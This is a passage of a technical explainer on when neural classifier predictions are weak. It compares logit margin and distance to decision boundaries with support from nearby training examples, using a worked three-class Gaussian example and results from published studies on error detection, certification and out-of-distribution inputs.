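# Confident and fragile predictions in neural classifiers: distance to decision boundaries and support from training examples

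## Two ways a class prediction can be weak

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed set of classes. It also outputs a number between 0 and 1 that users commonly read as its confidence. This number can be high even when the predicted class is wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two test photographs that a strong image classifier got wrong, calling one a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence and the other a stone wall with 88%.

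Researchers who study uncertainty estimation want better ways to tell when to trust a single prediction, so that doubtful cases can go to a person, such as a doctor or driver. A prediction can be doubtful because a small change to the input would flip the label, or because no training examples of the predicted class resemble the input. A prediction may have either weakness, both or neither, and researchers disagree about which one an uncertainty estimate should measure. Some use the classifier's margin between classes, some use the training examples near the input, and some report the two separately.

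### From input to probabilities

Most classifiers in this literature have two parts. A feature extractor, which makes up nearly all of the network, turns the input into a list of numbers called features. In one common design, ResNet-18, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) becomes 512 features. Each input is then a point in feature space, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to lie close together there. A linear head follows. For each class k it computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant,

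z_k = w_k · h + b_k,

where h stands for the features, and w_k and b_k are numbers that the network learned in training. The result z_k is the logit of class k, a raw score that can take any value. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds classifiers on language models with the same final step; there h is the last hidden state that the model computes for a text.

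The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … ).

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and the largest is the softmax confidence. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, since adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. Crossing it changes the class the network predicts.

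### Margin, distance and support

The logit margin is the gap between the highest and the second-highest logit. Anyone who runs the network can calculate it from the output alone.

The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class, or in symbols, the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ receives a different label from x. The size ‖δ‖ can be straight-line distance or, as often with images, the largest change to any single pixel value. Papers call the boundary distance the input margin, or just the margin, so it is easily confused with the logit margin. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that the logit margin is a gap between output values, while the boundary distance is a length in the space of inputs, and that a larger logit margin need not mean a larger boundary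 distance.

Multiplying every weight and constant in the linear head by ten makes all logit margins ten times larger and raises softmax confidence, but it changes no input's label and leaves the boundary where it was. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) points out that a network built from ReLU units (units that output zero for negative values and pass positive values on) can also be rescaled so that its classifications stay the same while the distances in its hidden layers change. Neither rescaling affects the distance to the boundary measured in the input, but that distance is harder to compute. In feature space, the distance to the boundary between classes i and j is exactly (z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖, because the head is linear. The feature extractor rules out a similar formula for distance in the input, and computing that distance exactly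 is intractable for deep networks. Researchers therefore search for a nearby input with a different label. The distance to the nearest one found is an upper limit on the true distance, since a closer one may exist.

Experiments are therefore needed to show how well the quantity that takes little compute tracks the one that takes much more. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on image classifiers trained to resist attacks. The rankings agreed closely for most of the networks, with correlations of up to 0.86, but much less closely for two.

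Training support is how many training examples of the predicted class lie near an input, and how close they are. Researchers measure it in several ways, usually in feature space. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses the distance from the input's features to the nearest class centre, scaled by how widely the training features spread in each direction. *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) uses a kernel density, which averages a similarity score between the input and every training example, so that many close examples give a high value. Schmaltz sorts the training examples by distance and counts how many in a row, starting from the nearest, share the predicted label and were classified correctly. Sun and colleagues prefer feature space to raw pixels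 because the network learned it for the task. However, support measured there depends on what information the feature extractor keeps.

### Three clusters and four points

An example with two input numbers, x and y, is simple enough to compute all of these quantities by hand. Three equally common classes, A, B and C, have training clusters centred at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) respectively. Each cluster is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with standard deviation 1 in every direction. There is no feature extractor, so input space and feature space are the same.

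The density of a class at a point is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the class centre. Expanding the squares gives these exponents:

- for A, −(x² + y²)/2
- for B, −(x² + y²)/2 + 4x − 8
- for C, −(x² + y²)/2 + 4y − 8

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each class is its density divided by the sum of the three densities. The term −(x² + y²)/2 appears in every exponent and cancels, leaving a softmax with logits 0, 4x − 8 and 4y − 8. Lee and colleagues give the general derivation, which holds for Gaussian classes that all spread in the same way. Here the classes are also equally common and equally wide in all directions, so two classes tie on the perpendicular bisector of the segment between their centres, a result that *Dynamics to decision* (2026) proves in a related setting. A therefore borders B at x = 2 and C at y = 2, and its region is where x < 2 and y < 2. The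 border between B and C runs diagonally outward from the corner at (2, 2).

This classifier outputs the true class probabilities, so no classifier can do better on these classes. Real networks are not guaranteed to output the true probabilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) shows with a simple example that training with a softmax does not by itself produce Gaussian features of equal spread.

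Here, the support at a point (x, y) is the share of class A's examples that lie farther from A's centre than the point does, which is exp(−(x² + y²)/2). This also equals class A's density at the point divided by its density at the centre. The table compares four points that the classifier assigns to A.

| Point | Position | Logit margin | Softmax confidence | Boundary distance | Share of class A farther out |
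|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (0.2, 0.1) | 7.2 | 0.999 | 1.8 | 97.5% |
| P2 | (1.9, 0) | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 16% |
| P3 | (1.9, 1.9) | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.1 | 2.7% |
| P4 | (−20, −20) | 88 | about 1 | 22 | practically 0% |

For example, in the P2 row, the logits are 0 for A, 4 × 1.9 − 8 = −0.4 for B and −8 for C. The margin is therefore 0.4 and the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4 + e^−8), or 0.60. The share farther out is exp(−1.9²/2), or 16%.

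P1 is in the middle of its cluster and is not weak in either way. P2 and P3 are equally close to a boundary, and moving either one just over 0.1 to the right changes its predicted class from A to B. P2 has more support, because examples of A are about six times as dense around it as around P3. P3 lies in the corner where all three classes meet, 2.7 standard deviations from the centre of its own class.

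Softmax confidence falls from 0.60 at P2 to 0.43 at P3 because P3 has two close rivals and P2 has only one, not because of the difference in support. The point (1.9, −1.9) is exactly as far from A's centre as P3 is, so it has the same 2.7% support, but it is far from class C. Its confidence is 0.60, the same as at P2.

P4 is the most troubling case. It has the largest margin of the four points, twelve times that of P1, and its confidence is 1 to dozens of decimal places. Yet it lies 28 standard deviations from the centre of A, and the chance that class A would produce an example so far out is about 1 in 10^174. The margin and confidence can still be high because softmax cancels the term −(x² + y²)/2, which measures how far a point lies from A's centre and whose exponential is the support in the last column. The remaining terms only compare A with B and C, and A wins at P4 because B and C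 are even less likely to have produced the point. The confidence carries no information about whether any of the three classes could plausibly have produced it.

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) describe the same asymmetry in terms of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A detector that uses softmax confidence and wrongly flags at most 5% of the training data will catch an unfamiliar input only if it is closer to a decision boundary than 95% of the training data. A detector that uses density will catch any input outside the training clusters. P4 is outside the clusters but not close enough to a boundary, so only the density detector catches it. This example does not show how often trained networks map unfamiliar inputs to places like P4, although a theorem shows that ReLU networks can reach arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

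In this example, the logit margin of every point in A is exactly four times its distance to the boundary, because the weights of A differ from those of B and of C by a vector of length 4. This ratio does not hold everywhere in the picture. The point (4, 3.9) is classified as B with a margin of 0.4 over C, the same margin as P2 and P3, but it is only 0.07 from the boundary because the weights of B and C differ by a longer vector.

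### Attacks, unfamiliar inputs and the option to decline

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the classifier's output. The smallest one at P2 is the step of just over 0.1 to the right. A change of output is reasonable there, because P2 really could be an A or a B. Adversarial perturbations became notorious because they also work on inputs that a person would classify without hesitation. Xu and colleagues started one experiment with an image classifier that labelled 85% of ordinary images correctly but none correctly under attack. Text classifiers are also vulnerable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a classifier correctly labelled negative, but labelled positive after someone replaced the word "this" with "that".

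The word "chosen" matters in the definition because whether a step crosses the boundary depends on its direction. A step of length 0.15 from P2 crosses only if it points within about 48 degrees of the shortest path to the boundary, which is true of roughly a quarter of all directions. With thousands of input numbers instead of two, and a flat boundary at the same distance, almost no random step of that length would cross. This is why a network can be vulnerable to attack but tolerant of noise. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) infers from the existence of adversarial examples that natural images mostly lie near a boundary, and also notes that networks withstand random noise rather well. Boundary distance is therefore a worst-case measure, unlike checks such as the one in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026),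 which records how often a label survives harmless changes such as a two-degree rotation.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. In Pearce and colleagues' illustration, a network trained on handwritten digits receives a picture of clothing. Training support depends on where an input lies relative to the training examples, which doesn't always reveal its source. P3 has little support, but about one example in 37 of class A lies at least that far out, so an ordinary member of the class could lie there. The only sensible explanation for P4 is that it came from a different source.

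Selective classification lets a classifier decline to answer when a score falls below a threshold. In Schmaltz's experiments on film reviews, for example, a method answers only when its estimated probability is at least 0.95, and it is judged by whether those answers are accurate often enough. The choice of score determines which inputs the classifier answers. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, the three-cluster classifier answers at P1 and P4. If it instead requires at least 5% of the class to lie farther out than the input, it answers at P1 and P2.

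Researchers compare scores without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Which cases count as positive depends on the task. If the task is to pick out the two points close to a boundary, P2 and P3, from P1 and P4, low confidence ranks all four positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Low support ranks only two of the four correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, because P4 has less support than either P2 or P3. If the task is instead to pick out the two points with the least support, P3 and P4, low support has an AUROC of 1 and low confidence has 0.5. A high AUROC on one task therefore doesn't show that a score will do better than guessing on another.

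Four hand-picked points exaggerate how separate the two signals are. In a trained image classifier, *ShiftGuard* (2026) found a rank correlation of about 0.39 between softmax confidence and a score based on distance from the class centres, where 0 would mean unrelated rankings and 1 identical ones. The distance measure was crude, so the figure may not carry over to better measures of support. The result still suggests that in practice the two signals share some information but are far from interchangeable.

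### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the literature describes these weaknesses with an older pair of terms. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with unlimited training data, because the classes overlap at the input being classified. Epistemic uncertainty could be removed by more training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give even odds in both cases, but can look up only the second answer in a dictionary.

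It is natural to call uncertainty near a boundary aleatoric, because a classifier that has learned the true probabilities places its boundary where two classes overlap and are equally likely. At P2, the true chances are 60% for A and 40% for B, and a million more examples would not change these figures. *JUCAL* (2026) states the general principle that someone who knew the exact class probabilities at an input would have no epistemic uncertainty there, even if several classes remained possible. Sun and colleagues likewise say that ambiguous cases near the boundary typically have high aleatoric uncertainty.

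Uncertainty from missing support can be called epistemic because new data can supply the support. The probabilities at P4 are exact only if there are no classes besides the three Gaussian ones. A learner with only the training examples cannot check this so far from them, where a fourth class might be centred. A few labelled examples from around (−20, −20) would settle the question. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) require epistemic uncertainty to be high when an input is unlike anything in the training set, and to drop once the input is added to the set and the model is updated. Density in feature space fits this requirement, since adding a point raises the density around it. The researchers also trained a network on growing portions of a set of handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. Feature density rose with the amount of data,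 while the entropy of the softmax probabilities, a measure of how evenly they spread over the classes, stayed about the same.

Mukhoti and colleagues add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for inputs that the training source could produce, because other inputs have no true mix of labels for it to describe. On that reading, the margin of 88 at P4 is not evidence of low aleatoric uncertainty. The match between the two weaknesses and the two terms is disputed. The definition of epistemic uncertainty is also disputed, because Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that more data from the same source may never reduce it at an input the source does not produce.

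## The view that the classifier's own margin is enough

The dispute over epistemic uncertainty may not matter to someone deciding which predictions to send for human review. They need a score that ranks wrong predictions below right ones, whatever caused the errors. Softmax confidence does this well, and the network already computes it in the forward pass (one run from input to output) that produces the label. The argument for relying on the margin is that any other signal should have to catch errors that the output misses, which few signals have done on ordinary test data.

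### Softmax confidence as an error detector

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made softmax confidence the standard baseline for finding errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel split each test set into examples the network got right and examples it got wrong, then measured how well confidence separated the two groups. The AUROC was 0.97 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.93 for photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 0.87 for photographs in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100). The networks' error rates were 1.7%, 5% and 21%, so detection was worst where errors were most common. For text, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 for judging film reviews to 0.96 for labelling parts of speech in newspaper articles.

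These figures measure how well confidence ranks predictions and reveal little about the confidence values themselves. The digit classifier's wrong predictions had an average confidence of 86%, and its confidence on pure random noise was 91%. Confidence still worked as a detector because it tended to be even higher on correctly classified digits. When errors are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. On CIFAR-10, averaged over the possible thresholds, only about 43% of the predictions flagged as errors were errors, compared with 5% for random flagging.

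Researchers later proposed many replacements but tested them in ways that made comparison difficult. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that much of this work measured the wrong thing, because an out-of-distribution detector gets credit for flagging any unfamiliar input, even one the classifier labels correctly. In their example, a classifier trained to tell apes from bears is given a picture of an ape of a breed missing from its training data. If it answers "ape", flagging the picture prevents no error. This argument favours the margin if the user cares only about errors, and not about whether a correct answer was lucky.

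Even the AUROC for errors can be misleading. Some methods change how the network learns, and therefore which errors it makes. A method that adds obvious errors can raise its AUROC while making the classifier worse. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve instead. This is the average of the error rates for the most confident prediction, the two most confident, and so on up to the full set. Suppose one of four predictions is wrong. If the classifier is least confident in that one, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If it is most confident in that one, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52. Lower values are better, and an extra error raises the value even if the error is easy to spot.

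They used this measure to compare softmax confidence with scores from several research fields, including the entropy of the output, averages over many runs with randomly disabled units, and separately trained confidence estimators. The test data covered tissue slides, wildlife photographs, corrupted images and classes absent from training. Softmax confidence was the best method overall, though not necessarily in every comparison. Kalita and Singh's *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues on medical images under realistic shifts, where no single score was best across settings.

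A confidence score can also use the other probabilities in the output, not just the highest. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, use past correct and incorrect predictions to learn which pairs of classes tend to share probability when the network is wrong. Their score adds up p_i × p_j × d_ij over all pairs of classes, where d_ij is large for pairs typical of errors. If a network often confuses cats with dogs, for example, a prediction split between those two counts as more suspicious than one split between cat and lorry. The score's AUROC was similar to that of softmax confidence and the other baselines, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, it let through the fewest errors in 11 of 20 experiments. Someone who operates at such a threshold may want the learned score, but it needs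 hundreds or thousands of labelled predictions.

### Measuring boundary distance

A common way to estimate boundary distance is DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label. It treats the class outputs f as if they were linear near the current input. Under that assumption, the distance to a tie between the predicted class k and a rival l is

|f_l − f_k| / ‖∇f_l − ∇f_k‖,

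which is the gap between the two outputs divided by the fastest rate at which a step can close it. DeepFool picks the rival with the smallest distance, steps towards it, recalculates and repeats until the label changes. In the three-cluster example the logits really are linear, so one step of 0.4 / 4 = 0.1 takes P2 to the boundary. The outputs of a deep network curve, so DeepFool may need several steps and can miss a shorter route.

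*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* used DeepFool to measure this distance for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after every epoch (one pass through the training data). In the main example, a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs to classify small pictures of clothing. Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later. It changed in a similar way for training and test images.

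The cause of the decline is unknown. Overfitting is unlikely because it would normally raise the test error, and the distance shrank while the test error was still falling. A shortage of capacity is also unlikely, because the same architectures kept larger distances under adversarial training, which replaced half of the images in each training batch with attacked versions. On handwritten digits, adversarial training nearly doubled the average distance.

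Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, under both ordinary and adversarial training. The researchers suggest that this happens because the training loss penalises mistakes, which pushes the boundary towards the misclassified images. They add that the network usually gives high confidence to both groups, so distance might help detect errors that confidence does not, but they did not test which measure ranks errors better. Because the distances shrink during training, a threshold chosen at one epoch would not suit a later one. The researchers extend the findings to CIFAR-10 in the abstract, but a notice at the end says those results will appear in a future version.

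If inputs can change only in discrete steps, researchers can check every neighbour of an input instead of relying on an attack. *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (Karr, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a classifier that assigns short stretches of DNA, called reads, to one of three viruses. The classifier uses Bayes' rule and is not a neural network. Each read has 404 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, because it has 101 letters and each has four alternatives (one of them a symbol for "unreadable"). About 65% of the wrongly classified reads had at least one neighbour with a different label, compared with 23% of the correctly classified ones. By the same counts, 39% of the reads with such a neighbour were wrongly classified, compared with 9% of the rest. The check is informative, but it misses about a third of the errors because every neighbour of those reads gets the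 same wrong label.

### Guarantees that a label will not change

A successful attack shows that the boundary is no farther away than the distance found. Guaranteeing that it is no closer requires a rule that connects changes in the logits to changes in the label. Kalita and Singh prove one. Let γ be the logit margin of an input, and let Δ be the list of changes that a perturbation makes to its logits. If the label flips, then

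γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖, the logit displacement, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

To see why, suppose that class j overtakes the predicted class k. Before the perturbation, the logit of k was at least γ higher than that of j. To close the gap, the change in j's logit must exceed the change in k's by at least γ, so

γ ≤ Δ_j − Δ_k ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_k|.

The sum of two non-negative numbers is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares. The right-hand side is therefore at most √2 × √(Δ_j² + Δ_k²), and including the changes to the other logits cannot make the root smaller. The factor √2 is the smallest that works, because a margin of 0.4 disappears if the top logit falls by 0.2 and the runner-up rises by 0.2, and √2 × √(0.2² + 0.2²) is 0.4.

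The rule guarantees a minimum distance if there is a limit on how strongly the network amplifies changes to its input. The Lipschitz constant L is such a limit, because an input change of length ε moves the logits by at most Lε. The label therefore cannot flip if γ is greater than √2 Lε, so the boundary distance is at least γ / (√2 L). In the three-cluster example, L is 4. P2 has a margin of 0.4, a guaranteed distance of 0.07 and a true distance of 0.1. The point (4, 3.9) has the same margin, but its guaranteed and true distances are both 0.07. The formula assumes the least favourable pair of classes, so it understates the distance for other pairs. With a deep network, users also need an upper limit on L, and a loose one shrinks the guaranteed distance further.

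Randomized smoothing avoids the Lipschitz constant by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier labels many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and gives the most common label as its answer. Suppose that a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, gets label A, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the smoothed classifier then answers A everywhere within the radius

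R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula comes from the least favourable case, a flat boundary at distance d. Noise then stays on the A side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), and solving for d gives R.

P1 lies 1.8 from the border with B and 1.9 from the border with C, so noise with σ = 1 leaves it inside A's region with probability Φ(1.8) × Φ(1.9) = 0.964 × 0.971, or 0.936. The radius is Φ⁻¹(0.936), about 1.5, while the original boundary is 1.8 away. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. For a real network, users must also estimate p by sampling noisy copies of the input, which takes many forward passes and leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

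Kalita and Singh offer a guarantee that takes less computation but covers only six mild changes to an image: a two-degree rotation, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. They apply these changes to n calibration images, which need no labels. For each image they record R, now meaning √2 times the largest logit displacement that any one of the changes causes. For a chosen failure rate β, the threshold q is the m-th smallest of these values, where m is (n + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. With 1,000 images and β = 5%, q is the 951st smallest. A new image receives a no-flip certificate if its logit margin exceeds q, so checking it takes only one forward pass.

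If an image with a certificate flipped, the rule above would give q < γ ≤ R, so the image's R would exceed the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands above the 951st is at most 50 in 1,001, just under 5%.

The bound held in all 84 runs used to test it. At β = 5%, about 23% of images received a certificate, and only 0.02% of all images both received one and had their prediction flip. The networks correctly classified 98.9% of the images with certificates and 82.6% of the others, so the certificate also served as a strict filter for reliable predictions.

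The formal guarantee is weaker than these results, however. It limits the share of all images that both receive a certificate and flip, not the share of certified images that flip. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, only 1.2% of images received a certificate, so the 5% limit would have held even if all of them had flipped. The observed flip rates are therefore better evidence for the certificate than the guarantee is. The certificate also covers only the six changes, so it sets no minimum distance to the boundary and offers no protection against an attacker.

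### Whether perturbation tests find more errors

Kalita and Singh apply the six changes to every new image and combine the results into a consistency score. Half of the score is label stability, the share of changes that leave the label the same, and the other half reflects how little the confidence moves. Each image then needs seven forward passes instead of one, and the measured slowdown was 8 to 15 times. The question is whether the score provides any information about errors that the original output does not.

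The √2 rule suggests that a consistency score may not add information beyond the margin. Whether a label flips depends on the margin and the logit displacement, and the original output already contains the margin. Kalita and Singh turn this into a redundancy condition. The condition is that, among images with the same original logits, the displacements are statistically independent of whether the prediction is correct. If it holds, knowing the displacements does not change the chance of an error, so no score that uses them can have a higher AUROC than the best score based on the original logits alone. Even then, a consistency score could beat softmax confidence, which may not be the best score based on those logits.

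To test the condition, they sorted the images in each of the 84 runs into ten groups by logit margin and checked whether displacement separated correct from incorrect predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to chance, and the AUROC exceeded 0.5 in only 37 runs. Label stability was only slightly better, at 0.535. At a given margin, the six changes moved correct and incorrect predictions by similar amounts.

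The wider comparison covered 201 evaluations, with three runs for each combination of network and dataset. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors on clean images. Frozen networks keep the features they learned on a large general image collection, and only their linear head learns the new task.

| Networks | Evaluations | Softmax confidence | Logit margin | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
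| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen varied architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of five linear heads | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 |

Softmax confidence beat the consistency score in every family. For the frozen convolutional networks the gap was 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.073. The gap was smallest, at 0.016, for networks trained fully on CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence and the logit margin were almost interchangeable for this task.

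Extra forward passes can still help when used to average the predicted probabilities. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. Kalita and Singh argue that averaging gives a better estimate of the class probabilities, whereas counting disagreements only adds a noisier measure of the same quantity.

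Confident errors, which a confidence threshold would let through, remain hard to detect with any of the scores. Each run had about 600 images predicted with at least 90% confidence, including about 15 errors. On these images, label stability performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.508. The consistency score reached 0.692 and the logit margin 0.773. The margin was the best of the three but much less reliable than over the full range of predictions.

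### Noisy, attacked and unfamiliar images

The redundancy condition can fail when something has distorted the original output. Kalita and Singh found this with 14 networks and a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Under four kinds of noise, the consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC, but under blur it was about 0.04 worse. Across 19 types of corruption, adding consistency to confidence generally helped more when the network was more overconfident, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the benefit and the amount by which average confidence exceeded accuracy.

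Blur was the most useful of the six test changes for noisy images. Alone, it gave an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. But the benefit did not carry over to unfamiliar corruptions. Under noise, the combination of confidence and consistency gained only 0.009 when fitted on clean images alone, and 0.002 when fitted on all the corruptions except noise. It gained 0.067 when the fitting data included other kinds of noise. To get the benefit, users would have to know in advance what sort of corruption to expect and have labelled examples of it.

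Attacks are designed to distort the output. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeatedly changes the image in small steps that make the correct label less likely, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The smallest limit tested was 2/255, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The table shows how well four scores separated clean images from attacked or unfamiliar ones. Class-centre distance is Lee and colleagues' measure of training support. Feature displacement is how far an image's features move under the six changes.

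| Score | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Class-centre distance | 0.723 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Feature displacement | 0.914 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

Under attack, softmax confidence did worse than guessing because the attack gives the wrong class very high confidence, so attacked images ranked as more reliable than clean ones. The consistency score reached 0.83 at the smallest limit, as the researchers had predicted before running the test, but feature displacement did better. These attacks were not designed to evade a detector, and an attacker who knows about the consistency score can evade it.

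The margin does better on unfamiliar images. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, which look very different from the training images, and on CIFAR-100 images, which look similar. Softmax confidence matched the class-centre distance on house numbers and beat it on CIFAR-100. Pearce and colleagues explain why softmax does better here than the three-cluster example would suggest. The comparison used small images and only one measure of support, so a better measure might still beat softmax.

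### Directions to a flip

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, point out that even a perfect measurement of the shortest distance to the boundary doesn't show how many directions lead to a different label. They are concerned with accidental changes to the input, such as measurement error. An insurer that rejects a customer, for example, may want to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. They propose measuring the probability that the label changes instead. The user describes the likely errors in an input as a probability distribution, draws many samples from it and counts how often the label changes.

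P2 and P3 are both 0.1 from the nearest boundary, but P2 has one boundary nearby and P3 has two. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 affects both coordinates, the label flips with a probability of about 16% at P2 and 29% at P3. The direction of the noise also matters. If measurement errors run mostly parallel to the boundary, the label may rarely flip even when the input is very close to it.

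Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on small datasets of flower measurements and radar signals, drawing 10,000 samples for each test point. The rankings partly disagreed, in part because extra distance hardly lowers the flip probability of a point well away from the boundary, which is already close to zero. They consider the sampling method suitable only for inputs with few dimensions, which excludes most images. The method also requires realistic assumptions about the errors, and changing those assumptions changed the results for the flower data.

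This is a sound objection to using shortest distance to measure robustness to accidental changes. The objection is weaker for attacks, since an attacker can choose the direction. It also doesn't show that flip probability is better at finding wrong predictions. Label stability, a rough estimate of flip probability from six changes, had an AUROC for errors of 0.700 in Kalita and Singh's frozen convolutional networks, compared with 0.874 for the logit margin.

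### Stable predictions without training support

Perturbation tests and boundary distances show whether a label would survive a change to the input, but not whether the network had suitable examples to learn from. Kalita and Singh found many stable errors in networks that classify retinal scans. One frozen network classified 63% of the test images correctly, yet its labels stayed the same under 91% of the test changes. Drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images and a quarter of the test images. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as any others.

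The researchers reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. Recognition of these two classes dropped from 77% to 9%, but the labels given to birds and cats still stayed the same under 82% of the changes, compared with 87% before. Adjusting the output can sometimes help. When they adjusted the retinal networks' logits for the true class frequencies in the test set, average recognition of drusen rose from 14% to 53%. That correction requires knowing or estimating the frequencies, and estimated frequencies closed less of the gap between accuracy and consistency than the true ones did.

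Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, took the mismatch between training and test data much further. They returned to the three viruses and randomly changed letters in the training reads, but left the reads to be classified unchanged. After each round of changes, they retrained four classifiers, including a small neural network. Accuracy fell steadily until each letter had about a 75% chance of being replaced, then collapsed. Because there are only four letters, the original letter is no more likely than any other at that rate, so the training reads had become noise.

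From then on, all four classifiers assigned almost every read to the same virus, an adenovirus. As the training data moved away from the reads under test, fewer reads had a neighbour with a different label. Agreement among neighbours can then suggest high certainty even though most of the labels are wrong. Without the true labels, someone would have to compare the reads with the training data to discover the problem.

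## The view that a prediction needs nearby training examples

Failures like that of the virus classifiers motivate a stricter rule, under which users should trust a label only if training examples of that class resemble the input. On this view, a large margin far from the training data is an unchecked extrapolation, so users should check for such examples before they consider the margin.

### Why caution pays far from the data

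Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give a mathematical argument for this rule. A model can learn the class probabilities from training data only for the kind of input that the training source produces. For other inputs, the true probabilities could be anything, so Liu and colleagues look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss.

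One loss they consider is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. At P4, the three-cluster classifier gives A a probability of almost 1. If the true label is B, the loss is almost 1² + 1² = 2. Equal probabilities for the three classes would give a loss of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3 whatever the true label. Any other prediction gives some class a probability below 1/3, and its loss is more than 2/3 if that class is the true one. The safest policy is therefore to use the learned probabilities on familiar inputs and equal probabilities on all others. This requires the classifier to measure how far an input lies from the training data.

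The argument rests on a worst-case assumption about unfamiliar inputs, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is conservative. Even if a network's training examples of trucks include no pickups, "truck" is still a better guess for a pickup than equal odds on every class. The case for caution is strongest where a confident error would do serious harm and nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

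### Near any class or near the predicted class

An input can be close to the training data without being close to the predicted class. Suppose a badly trained network labels the point (4, 0) as A. The point is the centre of cluster B, so a detector that checks for any nearby training data will accept it. But it lies four standard deviations from the centre of A, and only 0.03% of class A lies farther out, so a check against the predicted class would catch the error.

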